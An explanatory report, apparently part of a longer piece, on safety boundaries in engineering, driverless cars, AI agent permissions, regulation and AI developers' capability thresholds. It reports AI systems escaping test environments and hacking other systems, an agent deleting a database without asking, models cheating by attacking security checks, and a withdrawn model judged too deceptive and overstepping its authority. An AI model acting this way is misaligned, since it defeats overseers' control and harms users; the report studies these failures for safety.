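Texas City partly supports both sides. A study of ordinary startups would have found that operators routinely overfilled the tower. But someone who counted those startups as successes would have concluded that overfilling worked, since it protected the furnace. To see the danger, an investigator also had to ask what would happen if the liquid reached the top, a question that comes from hazard analysis. Studying normal work is most useful when somebody already has the hazards in mind.

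### Do resilience practices reduce accidents?

Most of the evidence comes from case studies. Woods himself describes researchers comparing cases in which people stretched a system successfully with cases in which it collapsed. He also cites companies that run large online services and deliberately cause small failures to practise recovering from them. Engineers then review what happened without blaming anyone. These cases show how people recover, but they don't give accident rates with and without the practices.

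The Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia. But Rochlin and colleagues describe how the ships also changed after the 1940s, with angled decks, a new optical landing aid and radar control of approaches. Because of these changes, and because the totals are not adjusted for how many aircraft the Navy had or how much they flew, we cannot tell from them how much the crews' habits contributed to the fall.

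Rochlin's team observed one carrier after the Navy cut two weeks from its training period to save money. The crew had to finish training during a demanding mid-ocean exercise, and the researchers judged the risks to people and equipment to be visibly higher. This is some evidence of the effect of cutting a practice, but it comes from one ship and is based on the observers' impression.

Surgery provides better numbers. Neily and colleagues (2010) studied a programme in American veterans' hospitals that taught operating teams to challenge one another about risks and to hold briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards. It was based on training for airline crews. The hospitals joined at different times, so the researchers could compare 74 that had taken the training with 34 that had not yet done so:

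| | Trained hospitals | Hospitals not yet trained |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 operations at the start | 17 | 15 |
| Deaths per 1,000 operations at the end | 14 | 14 |
| Fall in annual death rate | 18% | 7% |

After the researchers matched similar hospitals, the death rate fell about 50 per cent more in those with training. But the hospitals were not randomly assigned, and the trained group started with a higher death rate, so it had more room to improve. The teams also used checklists in their briefings, so part of the benefit may have come from specification. And most deaths after surgery are not the kind of surprise that resilience engineering is about. The study is good evidence for teamwork and speaking up, but only indirect evidence for the wider theory.

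Strong evidence that a practice prevents the rarest disasters would be hard to get. If a type of plant has one major accident per 1,000 years of operation, 100 plants would have about one in a decade. Even if a new practice halved the risk, a ten-year trial at those plants could not show it. Researchers would have to measure something they can observe more often, such as how quickly crews recover from faults in a simulator. They would then have to show that better results in the simulator predict fewer accidents.

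### Eighteen cases from aviation

Automation can extend what a crew can handle, but it can also use up the crew's margin without their knowing. *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations* (Rayo et al., 2025) re-analyses eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. It traces what each automated system did as events unfolded, and where the system's actions, the crew's understanding and the real situation stopped matching. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) lists the findings.

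An automated system can compensate for a fault in another system and keep the aircraft flying normally for a while, but it can also carry the aircraft into an unusual state from which the crew will find it even harder to recover. For example, an autopilot might be able to apply up to 10 degrees of correction to keep the wings level, while a fault needs one degree more every minute. The flight would look normal for ten minutes. Then the autopilot would reach its limit and hand over an aircraft that starts to roll at once. Rayo and colleagues found such "bumpy, large, and late transfers of control" in their cases. In this example, a display of the remaining correction would warn the crew while they still had several minutes, which is Woods's argument for measuring saturation.

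Other findings describe how systems interfered with crews and with each other. Automated systems sometimes counteracted or overruled crews trying to fix a problem. Connections between systems spread faults that would otherwise have stayed in one place. Some backups that looked independent shared a hidden dependency, like the alarm and trip that read the same pressure sensor. False alerts prompted crews to take the wrong action, and missed alerts delayed their diagnosis. Crews also could not always tell which system controlled what.

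According to the study, crews recovered from automation problems by reconfiguring the automated systems, for example by changing which ones were active. Managing that configuration was central to their role, but events sometimes moved too fast for them to keep up.

Nearly all the findings Woods lists are about automation as a hindrance, partly because of the choice of cases. A fault that automation corrects without trouble rarely leads to an investigation, so eighteen incidents and accidents cannot show how often automation helps. Hörhager (2025), in *Aircraft automation and human performance*, analysed 496 incidents reported to NASA and gives a more balanced picture. Pilots mostly think well of automation, and accident rates are falling, but in critical situations automation can increase pilots' mental load and reduce their awareness of what is happening. Automation clearly helped in the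 cases where Auto GCAS saved aircraft, and there the system had a single task and returned control as soon as it finished.

### Groups of people and software agents

Woods presented the aviation findings in December 2025 as a warning about AI agents. He expects people to give more authority to more capable software, so its mistakes will have larger consequences. He also thinks software can be literal-minded, a danger the mathematician Norbert Wiener described in 1950. A literal-minded system does the right thing according to its model of the world, but cannot detect when the world no longer matches that model. A person supervising it has a model of the software as well as of the world, and either model could be wrong.

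Adding agents creates more of these possible mismatches and more connections along which trouble can spread. Woods's main example is the Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025, in which one breakdown disrupted many seemingly unrelated services. By Amazon's account, one copy of a program that managed internet addresses applied an old plan over a newer one, and a second copy then deleted the old plan as out of date. Each copy was doing its ordinary job, but together they left an important service with no address. Because these were conventional programs, the outage shows how automated systems can fail together but not whether AI agents will do so more often.

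Thirty experts reached a related conclusion at a workshop in March 2026. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports their view that developers should analyse, before release, how one agent's failure could trigger failures in others that depend on it. It adds that a human supervisor may have too little time to review an agent's actions, or may see only the final output when the important events happened several steps earlier. Such a supervisor is no more likely to rescue the system than a pilot who takes over after the autopilot has reached its limit.

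To prepare for events outside the planned envelope, Woods wants designers to let people see what each agent is about to do next, and to have agents ask for help, or offer it, before they run out of capacity. He would also test people and agents together by disrupting their work to see how well they coordinate and whether they can resume afterwards. In tests of this kind that he cites, AI assistance helped or harmed performance depending on how hard the problem was, and explanations from the AI did not improve the joint result.

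Aviation provides good support for his case that people and automation need to coordinate, but the case is less certain for AI agents. An autopilot cannot recognise that it is in a situation its designers never considered, while an AI agent might, and could then stop or ask. But it has to do so reliably, and the agent at PocketOS deleted the database without asking anyone.

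## How are AI systems kept within limits when in use?

The makers of driverless cars start by restricting where and when a car may drive, rather than relying on it to recognise every situation it cannot handle. These restrictions define the car's operational design domain, which is the stated set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which its designers intend it to work. A company might allow its cars on the streets of a mapped city, at up to 70 kilometres an hour, in anything short of heavy rain. The software chooses the lane, speed and route within those conditions, so the domain serves the same purpose as a chemical plant's safe operating envelope.

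### Leaving the domain safely

On the scale engineers use for automated driving, a Level 3 car drives itself in stated conditions, but a person in the driver's seat takes over on request. At Level 4, the level of today's robotaxis, nobody supervises the car, so it must reach safety by itself. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reports that no car yet meets Level 5, which requires driving in all conditions.

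Some limits of the domain are easy to detect. The software can compare the car's position with a map and refuse any route that leaves the permitted roads. Weather is harder to detect, because the car needs sensors or forecasts. In fog, the software can compare the sensors' range with the car's stopping distance. With the reaction time and brakes assumed in the section on control theory, a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 120 metres to stop. If fog cuts the sensors' range to 80 metres, the car must slow to about 24 m/s, and at 40 metres to about 16 m/s. Driving at 16 m/s on a freeway where everyone else is doing 30 is dangerous too, so the car should leave the freeway before the fog gets that thick.

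A self-driving car that cannot stay within its operating domain has to reach a minimal-risk state, usually by pulling over and stopping. A hard shoulder is a much better place to stop than a live lane, so the software has to act while the car can still reach a good stopping place. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, also lets its cars query a human agent about a confusing scene.

A stop that is safe for one car may still cause trouble for others. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) mentions videos of Waymo cars that stopped at junctions during a power cut. If many cars stop at once, they could block a fire engine.

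All of this depends on detection. If the software does not recognise that a lane is closed, the car will drive on instead of looking for a safe place to stop.

### Waymo's crash record on city streets

Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The rates per million miles were:

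| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo's figures come from the crash reports that federal rules require. They include any crash in which someone was reportedly injured, inside or outside the car, regardless of who was at fault. The human figures come from police reports and traffic data for the same areas. Because crash rates vary between districts, Waymo's researchers gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. They also raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the difference would be smaller, but still about 74 per cent.

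Waymo's cars are compared with all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, and Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone.

The IIHS study provides an independent check, based on about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers reviewed the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By this measure, Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. In Austin its overall rate was 4 per cent higher, but the sample was small. The researchers could not calculate rates for other robotaxi companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

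The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes two limits of the IIHS study. The first is that robotaxis often drive empty, so their crashes have fewer people to injure. Waymo replies on its own page that the reduction is just as large for crashes in which airbags deploy, which they do whether or not anyone is inside. The second is that the study leaves out freeways, where human drivers have 22 per cent of their police-reported crashes. Waymo's comparison leaves them out too. The two studies are therefore good evidence that the cars are safe on city streets, but not that they are safe on freeways, where Waymo had problems in 2026.

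### Construction closures and the freeway ban

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025, after driving on California's freeways for years. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into a construction zone near Phoenix. Waymo cars there did the same five times on 19 April, and on 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure, according to The Washington Times (2026). EVMagz reports that Waymo suspended freeway driving in Phoenix and then, on 19 May, in all its markets.

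In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. It told the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that the software could fail to recognise a construction zone or could give too much priority to avoiding other hazards (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). In the second case, a car could have detected a closure and still driven into it. Waymo began installing a software update on 16 June, according to a copy of the recall notice, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

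After Waymo's cars returned to the freeways, they entered closures again. Three drove into an active construction site on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order covered only California, but Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere else too (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Freeways had been open to its cars in five areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

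Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It has to show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before they can return to California's freeways. Meanwhile, it plans to keep testing there with a trained specialist in the car. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that Waymo issued a further recall in November after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, and that it had no final fix for the problem.

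### Did narrowing the domain work?

Waymo took its cars off every freeway one day after seven of them drove into the same closure. This was much faster than writing a rule, which takes regulators years. Waymo also didn't need to understand the software fault first, because a car that never uses a freeway cannot enter a freeway construction zone.

The correction worked because it replaced a limit that the car has to perceive with one it can look up. Staying out of closed lanes depends on recognising cones and signs, which the cars sometimes failed to do, while staying off freeways requires only a map. Waymo had responded to flooding in much the same way earlier in the year. Its software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. As a stopgap that did not require the cars to recognise floods any better, the company tightened the weather limits on its service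 and updated its maps. All 3,791 affected vehicles had the change by 20 April, according to NHTSA (2026).

Waymo discovered the limit of what its cars could handle after they had crossed it, although roadworks are a common hazard on freeways. A team doing a HAZOP study of a robotaxi would probably ask early on what happens when a lane is closed. After years of freeway driving, followed by 13 entries and a software update, the company was still wrong about the limit. The second time, the state imposed one before Waymo did.

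A fleet also repeats its mistakes. If one human driver misreads traffic cones, the next may well read them correctly. Seven Waymo cars misread the same closure on the same day, presumably because they shared software. Shared software also lets the company correct the whole fleet at once, but until it does, one fault can endanger many cars.

The hardest decision is when to widen the domain again. Suppose a company wants to be 95 per cent confident that its cars enter fewer than one in 100 of the closures they meet. If each encounter carries the same risk, the cars need to pass about 300 closures without entering one. To show a rate below one in 1,000, they need to pass about 3,000. Simulations and test tracks can supply some of these encounters, but only if they resemble real roadworks. A major software change also weakens the evidence gathered before it.

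Waymo's pauses show that a company can pull back quickly after crossing a safety boundary. They also show that a good record in one domain, even over hundreds of millions of miles, is a poor guide to where the boundary lies in another. Nobody was hurt on Highway 101, perhaps because the cars still had a safety margin when they entered the closure, or perhaps only because no workers happened to be in their way.

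### Limits on software agents

A software agent has no roads or weather, but the company that deploys it can still define a domain by limiting what it can reach and do. The imaginary booking company from the section on organisations might set these limits for an agent that handles customers' requests:

| Limit on | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent can look up and change bookings but cannot run other commands | It changes the wrong booking |
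| Permissions | Its credential opens the records of one branch | It damages that branch's records |
| Spending | It can refund up to £100 at a time and £1,000 a day | It wastes £1,000 a day |
| Irreversible actions | It can mark a record for deletion, but only a person can erase it | The person erases it without looking |
| Unapproved actions | A person must confirm any change to more than ten bookings | The agent makes many smaller changes |
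| Lasting damage | The system keeps old versions of every record, so staff can roll back a change | An email has already gone to the customer |

Other software has to enforce these limits, because an agent can disregard its instructions, as the one at PocketOS did.

The daily spending limit is there because a limit on each refund does not limit the total. An agent with no daily limit could pay out £50,000 in 500 refunds of £100, each within its authority.

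Approval points use up people's attention. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each request takes two minutes to check properly, the reviewer needs nearly seven hours. In practice, the reviewer will start to skim. Companies therefore do better to let an agent take minor, reversible steps by itself and require approval only for the few that are expensive or permanent. Rollback allows this by making more actions reversible, although it can restore only what the system has recorded. For example, staff can reinstate a car rental booking that the agent cancelled by mistake, but not if another customer has already taken the car.

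### Typed action contracts for business software

Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, built and tested a system that combines several of these limits. It lets people operate business software, such as a client database, by asking a language model in ordinary words. The model can only propose actions from a published list and never accesses the database itself. Each action has a "typed contract" that specifies what information it needs and in what form, who may request the action, how to check the request, and which part of the existing software carries it out.

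Suppose an employee asks the model to update John's phone number. The system works through these steps:

1. It removes from the list every action that this employee is not allowed to take, so the model cannot propose them.
2. The model picks the update action and fills in the details.
3. The system checks the employee's permission again and looks for missing or invalid information.
4. It searches for John. If it finds three clients with that name, it changes nothing and asks which one the employee means.
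5. For sensitive requests or those with several steps, it shows the planned actions and waits for the employee to confirm them.
6. The business software makes the change through its ordinary code, with its own security checks.

Sohail and Haider tried 25 tasks with the limits on and again with most of the limits off. They designed many of the tasks to provoke errors, for instance by leaving out information or asking for something the user was not allowed to do. The security checks in the business software stayed on throughout.

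| Result | Limits on | Limits off |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Unsafe changes | 0 | 2 |
| Tasks in which a person had to step in | 8 of 25 | 0 |
| Average time for a routine action | About 6 seconds | About 4.5 seconds |

Both unsafe changes affected the wrong client. The business software did not catch them because the user had permission and the request was in the correct form. In the case with three clients named John, the model chose the wrong one and reported success.

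The limits also helped the model finish its work. When a user asked it to create a client called Acme, the system's reply listed the email address and phone number as missing, and the model asked the user for them. With the limits off, the model received only the message "Failed to create client", and it guessed the details until its third attempt succeeded. This is a small illustration of Rasmussen's argument that visible boundaries can make work more efficient.

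Sohail and Haider's trial is too small to provide much evidence. They ran each task once in each condition, in one company's software, and they were testing their own design. Even if the true rate of unsafe changes were 11 per cent, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 25 tasks. They argue that some of the limits need no repeated trials because code enforces them whatever the model does. That is a fair argument for permissions, if the code is correct, but it doesn't apply to ambiguous names, where the system asked for clarification in only three cases out of four.

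They also used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, arguing that a weak model makes a better test because it errs more often. A weak model does test whether the system catches mistakes, but the experiment did not cover a stronger model, which might make fewer mistakes yet be better at getting around the limits. Their design assumes a model that is useful but unreliable, rather than one that works against its controls.

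The contracts are themselves specifications, and people can get them wrong. One contract left out default values for some fields, and the system rejected five valid attempts in a row before the developers corrected it. An early version also calculated a user's permissions only at the start of a session, so it missed later changes. The approach is practical because each contract describes a single action, which is narrow enough to specify. The contracts do not fix the order in which the model combines the actions.

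### Harmless steps and harmful sequences

That freedom is also the main weakness. Suppose the booking company's agent is allowed to read customer records, write summaries and email business partners, all of which are ordinary tasks. If it puts private data from the records in a summary and emails that to a partner, it has leaked the data even though each step was allowed.

A permission list restricts which actions an AI agent can take, but does not check the state those actions lead to. An aircraft's safety filter can predict where a command will lead because the physics is well understood, but nobody has a comparable model for predicting the effects of sending an email. Checking every sequence of actions in advance is also impractical, because six permitted actions can form about 60 million different ten-step sequences.

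Deployers can make a permission depend on what has already happened. The booking company could block outside email for the rest of a task once the agent has read customer records. Sohail and Haider describe another system, Agent-C, that enforces the order of an agent's actions, for example by making it log in before it reads data. Rules like these work well only against combinations that somebody has thought of, so deployers again face the problem of listing every case.

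A company can also limit the effects it can measure. If customers normally cancel about 20 bookings an hour, the software could suspend the agent whenever cancellations pass 60. Like a relief valve, this limit works whatever the cause. However, many important effects have no such measure. For example, the company could not tell from the number of cancellations that the agent had been giving customers bad advice about insurance.

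Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Component Testing* that testers should judge an agent by whole sequences of actions in realistic conditions, because the same starting point can lead to different sequences on different runs. They sorted 262 papers on testing such systems by their main concern. In 105 papers it was agents' behaviour, and in only 14 it was whether evidence about a system stays valid as its memory, software and surroundings change. These counts measure the amount of research, not its quality. Waymo faced the neglected question when it had to decide whether an updated car was ready for freeways.

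Several agents can together exceed a limit that each one stays within. Ten agents that may each refund £1,000 a day can pay out £10,000 a day in total, so the company also needs a limit on their shared account. Permissions can combine as well. If one agent can read customer records but not send email, and another can send email but not read the records, the first can put records in a shared folder and the second can email them. Checking each agent separately would miss these problems, so whoever sets the limits has to treat the agents and everything they share as one system.

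### Test environments and monitoring

Developers often test agents in isolated environments, where mistakes should not damage anything outside. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that year that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The next section covers the European Commission's response. Isolation, like an aircraft's safety filter, works only if there is no way around it, and a computer system may have connections that its owners have forgotten or never knew about.

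If isolation or permissions fail, developers rely on monitoring. People or other software watch what the agent does and check its written reasoning for signs of trouble. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that newer models are harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

This affects some limits more than others. A missing credential stops an agent whether or not anybody can follow its reasoning, just as the freeway ban worked without an explanation of why the cars had entered the closures. The leaked summary is harder to prevent, because somebody has to recognise what a series of permitted steps will lead to before the email goes out. Where monitoring is weak, a deployer can give the agent fewer permissions to combine, though the agent will then be able to do less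 work.

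## How do regulators and AI developers set boundaries, and have they held?

A prescriptive rule specifies the measures a company must take, such as building a firewall of a stated thickness between the gas compressors and the living quarters on every offshore oil platform. A goal-based rule requires a result, for example that everyone in the living quarters has time to escape from a foreseeable fire. An inspector can check the firewall with a tape measure, but has to understand how fire would spread on that particular platform to check the escape time.

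Rasmussen preferred that regulators set goals rather than detailed rules, partly because American regulators needed six to ten years to write a detailed rule. He saw goal-based regulation, in which the regulator monitors results, as a form of closed-loop control.

He also saw that it required local managers to know every significant hazard and how the equipment responds to their actions, and to be willing to pay for maintaining the defences. Safety becomes one more criterion in ordinary business decisions, where it always competes with cost. Because critics fear that goals are hard to enforce, companies usually have to disclose their compliance documents to the regulator, local officials and the people at risk. This helps only if someone competent reads them, and at Moerdijk inspectors mainly checked that the documents existed.

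The people who set limits may also depend on the companies they are supposed to restrain. Rasmussen used tanker and ferry accidents to map such conflicts in shipping. When the shipping market slumped in the 1980s, competition weakened insurers and national authorities. Shipowners influenced the classification societies that certify ships, and neither group kept legislators properly informed.

### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

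On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Workers had removed a relief valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a plate. The night shift did not know this and started the pump when another one failed. Gas leaked and exploded. The platform's firewalls could resist a fire but not a blast. Two connected platforms kept pumping for some time, which fed the flames.

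After Lord Cullen's public inquiry reported in 1990, Britain changed its law to require a safety case for each offshore installation. A safety case is a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the operator has identified the major hazards and reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The operator cannot run the installation until the regulator accepts the argument. The company therefore has to make a convincing case, instead of the regulator having to find a violation of a prescriptive rule.

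"Reasonably practicable" means that a company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Suppose a blast wall costs £2 million and cuts the annual chance of an accident that would kill 50 people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Over 25 years the wall would save 0.11 lives on average, at about £18 million per life. British officials value preventing a death at a little over £2 million, so the company could argue that the wall costs eight times what it is worth. The regulator then has to decide whether eight times is "gross", which is a matter of judgement.

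The evidence that goal-based rules make work safer is encouraging but weak. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster found that from 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both. Britain and Norway used mainly goal-based rules, and the United States mainly prescriptive ones. But the two regions also differ in weather, equipment and types of work. Most of these deaths came from everyday accidents, and as Texas City showed, an injury rate is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Leveson complained in a 2011 paper that hardly anyone had carefully compared safety cases with other kinds of regulation.

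A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and they looked for evidence to support that assumption. They left about 40 per cent of the hazards unresolved, and nobody with the power to reject the case challenged them.

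### Price bands in the stock market

American stock exchanges offer a test of boundaries in a complex adaptive system because they automatically enforce numerical limits on thousands of trading programs that react to one another. On 6 May 2010, share prices fell sharply and recovered within about half an hour, and some shares briefly traded for a cent. Regulators responded with price bands, which exchanges began to use in 2013.

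The band extends a set percentage above and below a reference price, which is the average price over the previous five minutes. For a large company it is normally 5 per cent, so if the reference price is $100, shares can trade between $95 and $105. If the price is stuck at a limit for 15 seconds, the main exchange halts trading for five minutes and then restarts it with an auction. In 2015 the bands were twice as wide near the start and end of the day, when prices move most.

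Because the reference price follows the share price, the band limits how fast a price moves but not how far. A share that fell 1 per cent a minute would stay inside its band and still lose 45 per cent in an hour. The band is designed to move with the price, whereas the marginal boundaries that Cook and Rasmussen described gradually shift to follow actual practice without anyone intending it.

On 24 August 2015, American shares opened sharply lower after falls in Asia. The S&P 500, an index of large companies, was down a little over 5 per cent at its lowest, too little to trigger the market-wide halt at 7 per cent. But staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission counted 1,278 trading halts in 471 individual shares and funds that day.

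Exchange-traded funds were the worst affected. These funds hold a basket of shares, and their own shares trade on an exchange. Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning many of the underlying shares had opened late or were halted, so the firms could not value the baskets or trade them, and many cut back their trading or stopped. One large fund that tracked the S&P 500 fell by about a quarter at one point, roughly five times as much as the index.

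The bands then slowed the recovery. Suppose a fund worth $95 reopens at $60 because few people are buying. With a band of 10 per cent, its price can rise only to $66 before trading halts again. If each auction restarts trading at the previous limit, the fund halts at $66, $72.60, $79.86 and $87.85 before it can reach $95. The recovery takes at least 20 minutes, and until then the bands keep the price below what the fund is worth. Exchanges later changed how they set prices after a halt.

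China's experience was worse. In January 2016 it introduced rules that halted trading for 15 minutes when the main index moved 5 per cent and closed the market early at 7 per cent. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, apparently in part because investors hurried to sell before they were locked in, and the regulator suspended the rules.

American authorities kept their price bands with good reason, because the bands stop an isolated error from producing a trade at one cent. They work less well when many shares move together. Halting trading in one share is safe only if nobody needs its price to value something else. Similarly, one robotaxi can stop safely at a junction, but a whole fleet doing so may block the road.

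### Partitions and overrides for AI

*A Complex Adaptive System Framework to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (Sanyal, Sharma and Dudani, 2024) proposes regulating AI in the way markets are regulated. Sanyal is a member of the Economic Advisory Council to India's prime minister, which published the paper without endorsing its opinions. The paper rejects the European Union's risk classes for AI systems because a system's risk can change with its uses or abilities.

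They propose partitions between AI systems, whatever the apparent risk of each, so that a failure in one cannot spread. They compare these to firebreaks in a forest, which work wherever the fire starts. Each system would run in an isolated computing environment, and governments would discourage systems that connect everything to everything. People would have manual overrides at key points, and several qualified people would have to agree before a system took a high-risk action. A specialist regulator would keep one register of algorithms and another of unexpected events.

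Like a relief valve, a partition works whatever the cause of the trouble, but it can also make a system less useful. An AI system in a hospital is useful partly because it can read the laboratory's results, and applying partitions regardless of risk would mean losing this kind of usefulness everywhere. Cutting off one system can also deprive others of information they need, as happened with the market's circuit breakers in August 2015. Sanyal and colleagues write that market regulation "has proven effective", but the circuit breakers performed less well that morning than this suggests.

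The overrides need approval from a committee, which would be too slow for some failures. Exchanges, for example, halt trading automatically because no person could react in time. Overrides suit decisions that can wait, such as whether to connect a system to a power grid. The paper also calls for "clear, technically defined thresholds" but leaves the hard part, finding them, to regulators.

### Capability thresholds

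AI developers have set some capability thresholds for themselves, which are levels of ability at which they say stronger safeguards become necessary. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, compared safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found such thresholds in those of nine developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

A limit on a boiler forbids the operator to raise the pressure any further. A capability threshold usually lets the developer go on, provided the protection increases too, as if a plant could run at higher pressure once it had thicker steel. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, and the definitions include:

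| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help |
| Self-improvement | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career assistant | Fully automates AI research |

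OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified them. The harm in question is the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

These are goal-based rules that a company sets for itself. The company writes the goal, builds the safeguards and decides whether they are sufficient, so there is no equivalent of the British regulator, which can reject a safety case.

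### OpenAI's Astra models

The Critical level for cybersecurity had its first real test in August 2026. AI agents had recently escaped one of OpenAI's tests and broken into systems at another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models while engineers strengthened the research environment. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model that had not been involved in the break-in, was at the Critical level.

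OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It now runs code written by its models in isolated environments, with network controls meant to stop a single breach from opening a way to the internet. These are the kind of partitions Sanyal's group wanted, although OpenAI chose them after a breach and applied the strictest to its riskiest work. Monitoring software checks what the agents do and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

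An hour is quick for an organisation, but the agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds. For the released model, OpenAI therefore added monitors that can stop suspicious activity automatically.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), 27 days after its first warning.

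Whether the boundary held depends on its purpose. It delayed the model and led to stronger protection, at considerable cost, but it did not halt development altogether. Smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls, and OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, four days before it announced that the threshold had been crossed. The restart may have been consistent with the framework if the Critical safeguards had been specified by then, but OpenAI also made that judgment. Its leaders can reject the advice of their internal safety group, though a board committee oversees them.

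Astra's test results improve on those of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but some risk remains. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup>, or 59 per cent. Refusals are therefore only one layer of protection, and OpenAI also uses software to screen conversations and staff to investigate abuse. In another test, agents could cheat on very hard tasks by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra tried it in none.

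Four weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model also did worse than its predecessor in evaluations of whether it stayed within its authority and how it reported what it had done.

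This is better evidence of restraint than any written policy, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch. The model failed because of how it behaved, not because it crossed a capability threshold. Comparing a model with its predecessor also makes it easier to set a boundary, because people can object to an increase in deception without deciding how much is acceptable. But a badly behaved model could pass if its predecessor was just as bad, and small declines could add up over successive models if the company excused each one.

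### Anthropic's threshold and METR's reviews

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In an amended filing for its stock-market listing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

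Declaring a threshold crossed on the basis of a forecast is more cautious than waiting for proof, much like setting an alarm to sound while the pressure in a tank is still rising. Outside pressure may have contributed to the declaration. Five days earlier, METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which was based on Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

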